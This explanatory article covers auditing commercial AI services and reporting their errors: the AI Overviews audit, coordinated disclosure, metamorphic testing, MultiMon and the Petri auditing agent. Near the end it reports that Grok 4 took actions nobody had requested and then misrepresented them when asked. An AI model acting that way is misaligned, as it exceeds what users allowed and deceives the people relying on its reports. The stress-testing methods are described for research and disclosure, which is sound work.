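# Automated detection of errors in commercial AI services and how to report them responsibly

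## What is an error in an AI service, and what does reporting it involve?

Commercial AI services, such as chatbots, coding assistants and the summaries above search results, all make mistakes. Anyone outside the company can look for these mistakes by sending the service inputs and studying its outputs, and a program can do this many thousands of times. Responsible reporting means telling the people who can fix a mistake, and those it may hurt, without making the harm worse in the meantime. Software security has had rules for this for decades, but they developed around faults that are comparatively few, well defined and possible to patch, and it is unclear how many of them apply to AI.

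In the spring of 2026, one of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, included the claim that Artemis II, a crewed space mission, orbits the Moon. A page cited in the overview contradicted this, stating that the mission "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit" but loops around it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) caught the mismatch in an automated audit, described in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Their program entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model then split each overview into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. It marked 2,609 of the 98,020 claims, including the one about Artemis II, as contradicted by a source that the overview cited.

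Confusing an orbit with a flyby is unlikely to harm anyone, but a reader who sees only the summary cannot notice the error, and Google may well want to know about it. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes a thumbs-down button under each overview. The user clicks it, selects "Report a problem", picks a category and can add a few lines of text. The form sends these to Google with the latest query and its search results. This would be adequate for reporting one claim but slow for 2,609. Xu and colleagues publicly released their data and code. Their ethics appendix discusses the computing costs of their queries and the advertisements their crawler may have loaded, but does not mention a report to Google.

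It is also not obvious what such a report should have contained. Saying that an overview was wrong about Artemis II on a certain day is accurate, but it gives an engineer little to work with, because several parts of the service together produce the sentence on the screen.

### What an outsider is testing

An AI service uses a particular version of a model, the trained network that produces the text. It also has settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers, and a system prompt, a standing instruction that the provider places before the user's input. The service also includes hosting, the machines and software that run the model, and an interface, which can be a website, an app, or an API through which other programs send requests. The provider is the company that runs the service and can change it, and is not necessarily the company that trained the model. For example,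 the product Cursor gives its users access to Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

AI Overviews have even more parts. According to Xu and colleagues, a custom version of Google's Gemini model works with the search engine's ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a store of facts, and further rules decide whether a query gets an overview. In the Artemis error, the model may have misread a page, or the relevant page may never have reached the model. Outsiders can't tell which happened. The auditors saw the query, the summary, its links and the ordinary results beside it, but not the instructions to the model or the passages it worked from. Google also doesn't publish its criteria for showing or withholding an overview.

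A test under these conditions, by someone who sees only inputs and outputs, is a black-box audit. The tester can still hold the visible conditions steady. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser without cookies for each query and sent everything from one location in Virginia, so their results describe what Google shows to users in the United States. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it, and the reporter's location, since laws differ from place to place. An outsider may know the channel and location but have to guess the model and version.

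### A wrong output, a systematic failure, a fault in the service

The Artemis claim, taken alone, is one wrong output for one input on one occasion. It may not recur if someone repeats the query.

A systematic failure is a describable pattern of inputs on which a system goes wrong. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that AI Overviews answered questions about liver blood tests with misleading information. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, the summaries gave many numbers with little context and ignored the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality, so someone with liver disease might put off follow-up care. Google then removed the overviews for certain queries, such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". But Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical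 advice* (2026) reports that the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, found that slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still brought up the same summaries. Because a repair may cover only some phrasings, a tester who wants the whole pattern repaired has to describe it, which takes many more queries than finding one bad answer.

In other cases the service around the model gets worse while the model itself stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarizes the company's explanation that three unrelated product changes had overlapped while the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) stayed the same. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium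 to cut waiting times. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recounts that the company shipped a caching change with a bug on March 26. On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which in combination with other prompt changes made the model's code worse. Each change reached a different share of users at a different time, so their complaints were inconsistent. This category also includes silent model changes, in which a provider puts another model behind the same name without announcing it. A single transcript cannot prove a fault of this sort, so the reporter needs a comparison with how the service behaved before.

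Some of the outputs a test flags are not errors. These flags are false positives, and anyone who plans to report errors in bulk must account for them. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. In the audit of AI Overviews, the oracle was the cited page, as read by a language model. This worked badly for weather queries. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category matched their sources, and Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to forecasts that changed between when Google wrote the overview and when their crawler fetched the page.

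### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what a tester may find. Longpre and colleagues define it as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy related to safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. Because the policy can be implicit, Google does not need a written rule about lunar trajectories for the Artemis claim to count as a flaw. Google describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results", and a claim that the cited page contradicts does not meet that description.

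The definition of "flaw" is modelled on an older definition of "vulnerability" but is not restricted to security. CERT/CC, which helps to coordinate the handling of software faults, defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Longpre and colleagues instead define "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and they give "hazard" the same definition. The only difference they record is that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

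Security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws call for different handling, and in practice the difference is whether an attacker is involved. FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. It is clearest to call a flaw a "security vulnerability" if an attacker can exploit it to cause harm, for example by making an assistant leak another user's data, and a "behavioral flaw" if the fault lies in how a model answers or acts and no attack is needed. False statements and flattery are behavioral flaws. A hazard, in the safety engineers' sense, can be of either kind.

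Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. Including policy violations makes the category very wide. On a strict reading, the Artemis overview became an incident as soon as Google showed it to somebody. Their own form uses a narrower test, whether the flaw has harmed people, rights, property or infrastructure, and by that test the overview was not an incident. The health summaries are harder to classify. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a monitor that sorts AI news into incidents and hazards, relays experts' warnings that the errors could worsen health outcomes. Potential harm of this kind is a hazard. If one patient skipped an appointment because of a summary, there was also an incident, but a black-box audit would never find that patient because it records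 outputs, not what readers do with them.

### Who does the testing

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by how independent they are of the provider. The provider does first-party testing in house and hires a contractor for second-party testing. Third-party testers, such as Xu and colleagues, have no contract with the provider. Longpre and Appel treat these categories as a spectrum with grey areas.

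Testers roughly trade access for independence. A provider's staff can read the system prompt and the logs, and a contractor may get some of this access under agreed terms. Third parties usually get only what any customer gets, but the provider does not choose their questions or approve their conclusions. They also try things that nobody inside thought of. Access alone does not guarantee detection. During the Claude Code episode, Anthropic writes, "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified", and user complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal feedback.

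Providers may close independent testers' accounts or sue them, a risk that the other two groups mostly avoid. A safe harbor is a provider's promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith and within stated rules.

### Coordinated disclosure in software security

The standard way to report a security hole in a widely used product is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the provider first and publishes after an agreed or announced period. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which tells attackers about the hole before anyone can close it, and keeping quiet, which leaves users exposed to whoever finds it next. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its own *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

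The process starts with discovery. The finder, or someone acting for the finder, then reports the problem to the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. During triage, the vendor checks that the problem is real, ranks it against other outstanding problems and assigns it to someone. The vendor then develops and tests a repair, ideally a patch, and the parties publish the vulnerability together with its remedy. CERT/CC adds a last stage, deployment, because a patch protects only those who install it. This stage should be easier for a hosted AI service, because the provider is often both vendor and deployer and can change the service for all its users at once. The order of the stages can vary, and stages can recur, for instance when several companies receive the same report and each has to validate it.

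The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw keep it from the public. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as time passes and more parties are told, and that other people can find the same vulnerability independently. Evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner. People disagree about how far any of this should bind those who find behavioral flaws.

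Many companies also pay for reports through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Google has run one for its web services since November 2010. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes a newer program for AI products, which gives its top reward for attacks that alter a victim's account or data. The program excludes problems with the content of answers, such as the Artemis error, and Google wants people to report those through the feedback buttons in the product.

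The person who finds a flaw and the vendor sometimes need outside help because the vendor does not reply, the two disagree about whether there is a problem, or the same flaw affects products from many companies. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can then find the right contacts, validate the report, pass it to everyone affected and help set a publication date. Reaching everyone affected is especially important in AI because a flaw in one model is often present in similar ones. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI that would receive reports and route them to the affected companies, and later to the public.

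### Where AI errors fit the scheme badly

Suppose the Artemis report reaches an engineer at Google. Triage begins with reproducing the fault, so the engineer enters the query. The overview that appears may well be correct, because the outputs of generative models vary from run to run and the pages behind an overview change. Software bugs can be intermittent too, but an engineer can usually hope to find the condition that triggers them. With a language model, the engineer may only be able to measure how often the error occurs. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that a report about outputs state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

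The engineer may also reply that nothing is wrong. This is unlikely for Artemis, where a source plainly contradicts the answer, but it happened with the liver tests. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Both sides could be right about the numbers, but they disagreed over whether a correct range that doesn't account for the patient's age and sex is a correct answer. Vendors seldom have this kind of disagreement with the finder once they have reproduced a report of stolen passwords.

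Errors in a model can also be harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code and change them. If the error about Artemis II came from the model, it is spread over the weights, and correcting it reliably may require further training, which takes time and can disturb other answers. The provider can act faster by rewording the system prompt or blocking a query, as Google did for the liver tests, but other phrasings still got through. In software security, the release of a patch is a natural point to end an embargo. For a behavioral flaw, the nearest equivalent may be the release of the next version of the model, and even then someone has to run the queries again to check whether the flaw is gone.

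## How can a program spot a wrong answer without knowing the right one?

Xu and colleagues could check the claims in AI Overviews because Google had linked pages that ought to support them. Most answers from AI services come with nothing to check them against. A program can easily collect a million answers, but reliably deciding which are wrong can be difficult or impossible. Software testers call this difficulty in judging a test's output the oracle problem.

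For much ordinary software the problem is mild, because a programmer knows what a sorting function should return. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why it is severe for language models. Their answers are open-ended and depend on context, several different answers may be acceptable, and the same input can produce different outputs. Even the people who label the answers may disagree about which are correct. Failures can also be rare and depend on the wording, so a thorough test may need millions of inputs, and few testers could hire enough people to label them all.

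Testers therefore replace the human judge with a cheaper method. They can use a labeled reference set, compare rival services, use a language model to judge the output, or check a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how outputs should relate when inputs are related in a known way. Anyone who plans to send the results to a provider needs to know how each method goes wrong, because its errors end up in the report along with the service's.

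### Reference sets, rival services and model judges

A labeled reference set is a list of questions whose answers people have already settled. The program asks the service these questions and compares its answers with the settled ones. Because this tests correctness directly, it can catch even an error that every service makes every time. But it covers only the questions in the set, which may be very different from the ones users ask.

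The answer key can be wrong too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty problems and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Eight leading models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had been faulty. A program using the old key would have reported some correct answers as errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels to mechanical labeling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and ambiguous questions with no single defensible answer.

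Comparing answers from rival services requires no answer key and works for any question. It can also expose a wrong answer that one service gives consistently, which repeating the question to that service may miss. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable a second model finds the first model's answer and treats a high value as a likely error. This requires access to the second model's probabilities but not the first's, so an outsider could use an open model to check a closed service.

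If two services disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which. A more serious problem is that both can give the same wrong answer. When two models miss a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, they should pick the same one a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial correlation between models' errors, with agreement of 97% for one closely related pair. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not be better at checking each other.

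Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. Suppose two models judge claims that are all false, and they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The share that both accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors were independent, both models would accept 0.5% of the false claims, and comparison would expose nine tenths of the better model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the text outputs of open models. At that value the overlap is about 2.1%, and comparison exposes only 57% of the better model's errors. Picking models from different developers may not help much. When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairs from different families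 had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they jointly accepted almost as many false claims (8.9% against 9.8%).

Adding more services helps only up to a point, since no comparison can pick out the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds hardly any such questions in multiple-choice tests. But when the same science questions were asked in free-response form, there were some that no model got right. Most commercial services give free-form answers.

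A language model can also act as a judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Unlike text matching, a judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. According to the research reviewed in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to pass wrong answers, and judges that rely only on a reference have the same gaps as the reference.

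A model that grades answers can agree with humans on most of them and still raise many false alarms. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with grades given by hand. The model and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. But the model marked 37.9% of all answers wrong, and humans accepted more than a quarter of those (10.8% of all answers). These disagreements often arose because an answer was right but not very specific. Only 0.9% of all answers were passed by the model and rejected by humans.

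Like comparing services, using a panel of judges is a weak remedy because the judges tend to make the same errors. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of the 84 confident errors made by a quite different type of judge.

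### Metamorphic relations

These methods all try to establish whether a particular answer is right. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids that question by comparing a program's answers with each other. For example, a tester may not know the square of a long number, but does know that the number and its negative have the same square. If the program returns different results for the two, the tester can tell that it has a fault without working out the correct value.

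Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the general form. Let f be the system under test and x₁, …, xₙ two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is an implication

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the input relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the output relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs. The test reports a fault when Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false. If Rᵢ is false, a difference between the outputs is not evidence of a fault.

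For a paraphrase test, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". Cho and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise ("entailment"), contradicts it, or neither ("neutral"). The premise was about a man playing, and the hypothesis had him performing. The program had a language model paraphrase this source input to make a follow-up input, then sent both to GPT-4 with the same instructions. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the source and "entailment" to the follow-up. The inputs meant the same but the outputs differed, so the program recorded a violation, though it could not identify which answer was wrong. The researchers decided afterwards that "neutral" was right, because the man could have been playing at home.

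Metamorphic testing is attractive because someone only has to write a relation once, and a program can then apply it to any number of unlabeled inputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, found 70 studies that apply the method to language models or systems built on them. The relations in these studies cover made-up facts, social bias, generated code, dialogue and agents.

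A paraphrase test misses errors that a service repeats consistently. If a service wrongly claims that Artemis II orbits the Moon however the question is phrased, it passes every such test. Gorbett and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests that use pairs of opposite statements. If a model accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, a program can detect the contradiction without doing the arithmetic. But if the model accepts only the false statement, its answers are consistent, and the test can't distinguish it from a model that is right. Similarly, while Google displayed much the same misleading liver-test summary for several phrasings, a paraphrase test would have found nothing. Once Google had removed the summary for one phrasing but not another, the test would have flagged the pair.

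### Structure-invariant testing

Machine translation was an early and fairly clean application to commercial services. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) is based on the observation that sentences that differ in one word should usually have translations with the same grammatical structure. The program it describes doesn't need reference translations or access to the translator's internals.

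It begins by generating similar sentences. The program hides one noun or adjective at a time and has BERT, a language model from Google, propose words that fit the gap. It keeps replacements of the same part of speech. From "I live on campus with smart people" it can get versions with "cute" and "tall". It then sends all versions to the translation service. In 2019 Google Translate returned Chinese sentences with these meanings:

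| English source | Meaning of the Chinese translation |
|---|---|
| I live on campus with smart people. | I live on campus with smart people. |
| I live on campus with cute people. | I live on campus with cute people. |
| I live on campus with tall people. | I live on campus, I am tall. |

Next, a parser works out the structure of each Chinese sentence. The version that performed best used dependency parsing, which records how each word relates to another, for example as its subject or modifier. The program then counts the relations of each type in each translation and adds up the differences from the translation of the original sentence. The "smart" and "cute" translations share a structure, whereas the third omits the people and describes the speaker as tall. If the total difference exceeds a threshold, the program reports an issue, which consists of the original sentence and the variants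 whose translations differ most from the original's, along with all their translations.

He and colleagues ran this on 200 sentences from CNN articles about politics and business. The program reported 92 issues for Google Translate and 100 for Bing Microsoft Translator. Checking by hand, the researchers found real translation errors in 64 and 70 of these, respectively, or about 70% for each service. They call this figure top-1 accuracy, the share of reported issues in which either the original sentence or the single most deviant variant has a faulty translation. It doesn't measure how many errors the program missed. Both services have changed a great deal since, so the counts are out of date, but the method would work on any translator today.

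With a higher threshold, the program reports fewer issues, but the reports are more reliable. On Bing, a threshold of 4 gave the 70% accuracy, and a threshold of 15 raised it to 86%. Since the web supplies so many sentences to test, He and colleagues suggest that a tester could keep running the program at the higher threshold.

The false alarms had three main sources. BERT sometimes produced odd sentences, for example by changing "on the way" to "on the fact". The parser sometimes got the structure wrong. And some sentences have several correct translations with different structures, such as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

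### Referential transparency

The same researchers then kept the words fixed and changed the text around them. In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, He, Meister and Su (2020) borrow the term from programming, where a referentially transparent function always returns the same value for the same argument. Applied to translation, it means that a noun phrase should have a similar translation wherever it appears.

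A program called Purity extracts noun phrases from a sentence and pairs each one with a longer phrase or sentence that contains it. It has the translation service translate both, then counts the words (for Chinese, the characters) in the short translation that are missing from the long one. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly on its own, but it translated "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" as something like "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie".

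On the same 200 sentences, Purity found 123 distinct erroneous translations from Google and 142 from Bing. Of the pairs it reported, 79.3% for Google and 78.3% for Bing contained a real error. Most false positives arose because a phrase has more than one good translation, as with "parts" in "other parts of the world". When He and colleagues tolerated up to two missing characters, 115 of the 122 remaining pairs contained real errors. At a tolerance of five, every report was correct, but only 13 were left.

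Purity probably has fewer false alarms than structure-invariant testing because it takes phrases from published text instead of inventing sentences, but it does not replace the older program. In a comparison by He and colleagues, Purity, structure-invariant testing and a third tool, TransRepair, all caught only 14 of the same erroneous translations. Another 207 were caught only by Purity, and 155 only by structure-invariant testing. Each tool evidently finds a different part of a larger set of errors, so the number that any one tool finds is a poor estimate of how many the service makes.

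### LLMorph, and how many flags are real

Translation tests work with fairly constrained outputs. To see how the method does on other language tasks, Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations and implemented 36 of them in a tool called LLMorph. Some of these make mechanical changes, such as adding spaces or swapping letters, and others need a language model to rewrite the input. They tested three models (a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2) on question answering, inference, sentiment analysis and extracting relations between entities. They ran 561,267 tests, each on a source input and what LLMorph derived from it.

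On average, 18% of tests violated the relation. The rate ranged from almost nothing to 80%, depending on the relation, and GPT-4 did best with 14%. The researchers then checked a sample of violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults and 38% were false positives. The paper gives the size of this sample as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its results section. The introduction also reports an ambiguous "average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", but Terragni, one of the three researchers, later repeated the figure of 937 and gave a true positive rate of "around 62%", so only the count is in doubt.

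Suppose a tester runs 10,000 pairs and the model behaves as these three did on average. The program would flag 18% of the pairs, or 1,800. Of those flags, 62%, or about 1,116, would be real faults. The other 684 would be false alarms, and someone would have to check each one before discarding it.

This is a rough guide for any particular run, because the researchers sampled evenly, taking three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. In a real run, the relations that fire most often produce most of the flags. *LLMORPH*, a companion paper on the tool (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), reports false positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. At those rates, 1,800 flags could include anywhere from 540 to 1,800 real faults. A tester would do better to check a random sample of their own flags. If 62 out of 100 turn out to be real, the total would be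 between roughly 950 and 1,290, allowing for ordinary sampling error.

Some of the pairs that pass also contain wrong answers. Cho and colleagues used labelled datasets so that they could compare the two kinds of oracle. In about 27% of tests, the relation held even though the answer to the source input was wrong according to the label. That would be about 2,700 of the 10,000 pairs, more than twice the number of real faults among the flagged pairs. The figure is somewhat too high because the labels for relation extraction allow only one answer where several can be correct, but consistent errors are clearly common.

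### Why ambiguity keeps producing false positives

The rule about squares has no false positives, because −x is exactly the negative of x and two numbers are either equal or not. With language, both the relation between the inputs and the comparison of the outputs are approximate.

On the input side, the rewriting may change the meaning. Bad rewrites were the most common source of false positives for Cho and colleagues. One misspelling relation turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model can't reasonably be expected to answer. Whether a rewrite should change the output can also depend on the task. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should both be labeled "positive". If the system returns a score instead of a label, "excellent" should score higher, and a test that requires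 equal scores will flag a correct result.

Two different answers can both be right, such as "son" and "successor" when a model is asked how Charles I and Charles II are related. The program also has to judge whether two free-text answers mean the same thing, and it can get this wrong. LLMorph uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are, and treats any pair scoring above 0.8 as equivalent. In question answering, 31% of the false positives arose because this comparison missed an equivalence, for example between "unknown" and a similar reply.

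Even people can disagree about which answer in a flagged pair is wrong. In the companion paper, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. It answered "unknown". With extra spaces in the input, it answered "cirque". The researchers count "cirque" as the error because, they say, cirques form glaciers, not the reverse. But glaciers do carve cirques, so "unknown" is defensible only because the instructions limited the model to the supplied text. Extra spaces should not change the answer, whichever one is right, but a provider who received "cirque" as an example of a false answer could reasonably object.

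Repeating the test does not remove these cases. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 violating tests nine more times, and 62% of them failed in more than half of the ten runs. Keeping only the violations that recurred in every run would retain 21% of the real faults but 46% of the false positives that came from bad rewrites. These false positives recur more often because a rewrite that changes a question's meaning reliably changes the answer.

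Checking the rewrites before using them helps more. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and discarded those too close to the original wording. The rest had to pass a model judge and a program that tests whether each question implies the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, they agreed that both questions meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two newer models screened 285 rewrites, and the researchers dropped any that either model rejected, leaving 262. Such screening reduces the problem, but a few percent of the pairs that pass may still differ in meaning.

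### Newer models

Those few percent matter more as models improve. The models that LLMorph tested are old, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, and found that paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 points. But up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, with gains and losses largely canceling out. Random variation explains only part of this switching. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the open model Qwen-3 8B was tested twice on the questions in one benchmark. It got one answer right and the other wrong in 6.6% of cases when the wording stayed the same, and in 17.2% when the wording changed. Specialized systems can be just as unsteady. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), image models for pathology changed 8% to 23% of their answers under paraphrase, with no detectable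 change in accuracy.

Other recent results are less worrying. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average consistency scores between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1, though for only 15 questions, all about bird flu. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable shift in the behavior of four recent models when the wording changed. But it compared overall rates, so individual answers may still have flipped in both directions.

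The type of rewrite seems to account for some of the disagreement. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested several commercial models on 350 simple logic questions, each in five versions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 86.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 98.9% to 60.3%. Superficial rewording did little harm, and across the models, between 94% and 99.7% of questions survived a change to the passive voice. Double negatives caused more trouble, as did contrapositives, which turn "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 improved on nested negation, but on questions about "all" and "some" it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time.

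These figures change the earlier calculation. GPT-5.4 got both versions right for 98.7% of the passive-voice pairs, so at most 130 of 10,000 such pairs would contain a fault. If the rewriting program altered the meaning in 2% of pairs, the best rate that Faghih and colleagues achieved, it could add up to 200 false alarms, which would then make up most of the flags. With contrapositives, where GPT-5.4 managed 93.8%, up to 620 pairs would contain a fault, and the same 200 false alarms would make up about a quarter of the flags. A tester who wants reliable flags from a strong model should therefore choose relations on which the model makes more errors. However, few users phrase their questions as contrapositives, so a provider may not hurry to fix the faults found this way.

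## How do automated auditors find patterns of failure, and how common are those failures?

Metamorphic tests and model judges find individual errors, but a description of what those errors have in common is more useful to a provider. For the liver tests, a description such as "gives a normal range without considering the patient's age and sex" would have covered even the wordings that Google's repair missed. A tester can also check a description by writing new questions of the same kind, which should fail too. If few of them do, the description is wrong or too vague, or the original errors were mostly unrelated.

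People used to find patterns of failure by reading through the errors. Language models can now propose a description of the pattern, write new inputs and run the whole test.

### MultiMon

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presented an early system of this kind, MultiMon, which looks for errors in services that turn text into pictures. Many of these services relied on CLIP, a model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which the rest of the system makes the picture. If two sentences with different meanings get nearly the same embedding, the service will draw nearly the same picture for both, and at least one picture must be wrong. Tong and colleagues call this erroneous agreement. Checking for it reverses a metamorphic relation, since here different inputs should give different outputs.

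MultiMon first collects examples by comparing every pair of sentences in a public collection of short descriptions and keeping the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings. To avoid pairs that mean the same thing, it drops any that a second embedding model, trained on text alone, also rates as similar. One pair it keeps is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". This step takes little compute because it doesn't generate any pictures.

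MultiMon then prompts a language model to describe the general types of failure in the pairs, specifically enough for someone to reproduce them. GPT-4 produced short descriptions, for example that the embedding may not capture negation or may not distinguish past events from present ones.

In the last step, GPT-4 takes one description at a time and writes new pairs to fit it (82 in the main experiment). A description's success rate is the share of its new pairs whose CLIP similarity exceeds 0.88.

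MultiMon found 14 systematic failures using GPT-4. CLIP tended to ignore negation, quantifiers such as "few" and "many", differences in number, spatial relations, and who does what to whom. Twelve of the 14 descriptions had success rates of at least 50%, and seven reached 75%. GPT-4 could have learned of these weaknesses from its training data, so the researchers also asked it for failures without giving it any pairs. It produced only two of the 14, and the average success rate was 29.3%.

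Similar embeddings make a wrong picture likely but not certain, so Tong and colleagues tested 100 pairs of captions from MultiMon and 100 from a control version that started from random pairs. They sent each pair to either the commercial service Midjourney 5.1 or one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labeled the pictures without knowing whether the pair came from MultiMon or the control. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the control pairs. The researchers also found errors in DALL-E, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, and in two open-source systems. One of these, the video model VideoFusion, showed a turning turbine when asked for "a wind turbine at rest".

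The commercial DALL-E 3, which came out later, uses its own embedding model, yet about 69% of the inputs that the researchers tried on it produced errors. They tried only 27 inputs, all taken from the figures in the first version of their paper, so these were probably among the more striking failures. Still, the result suggests that systems built from different parts can share a weakness.

A flaw in a shared component is hard to report because it concerns many companies at once. Tong and colleagues point out that repairing CLIP would not be enough, because most of the systems that use it would need retraining on the new embeddings. They also used MultiMon to examine Midjourney's safety filter and sent the company their results before publishing.

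### Agents that hold the conversation

MultiMon tests single inputs, but flattery or a poor response to a distressed user may only appear after several turns, and the tester has to base each new message on the last answer. An auditing agent is a language model that plans and conducts such conversations.

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, is a widely used tool for automated auditing. It uses one model, the auditor, to test another, the target. The auditor receives a seed instruction, a short text naming a scenario or behavior to explore. It can then write the target's system prompt, send messages as the user, and make up tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different continuation. A third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript and scores the target's behavior on dimensions such as deceiving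 the user.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from a library of 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users more often than the others, and its transcripts showed a pattern of taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when asked. A provider could act on that description but could not get it from the average score alone.

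The 1,086 scores are less informative than the same number of independent scores would be, because each group of three concerns the same conversation and model judges tend to make the same mistakes. Some scores may also be missing. Since version 3.0.6, a judge's refusal to score a transcript leaves a blank instead of crashing the run, according to the version history kept by Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri. If judges refuse the most disturbing transcripts more often than others, the averages will look better than they should.

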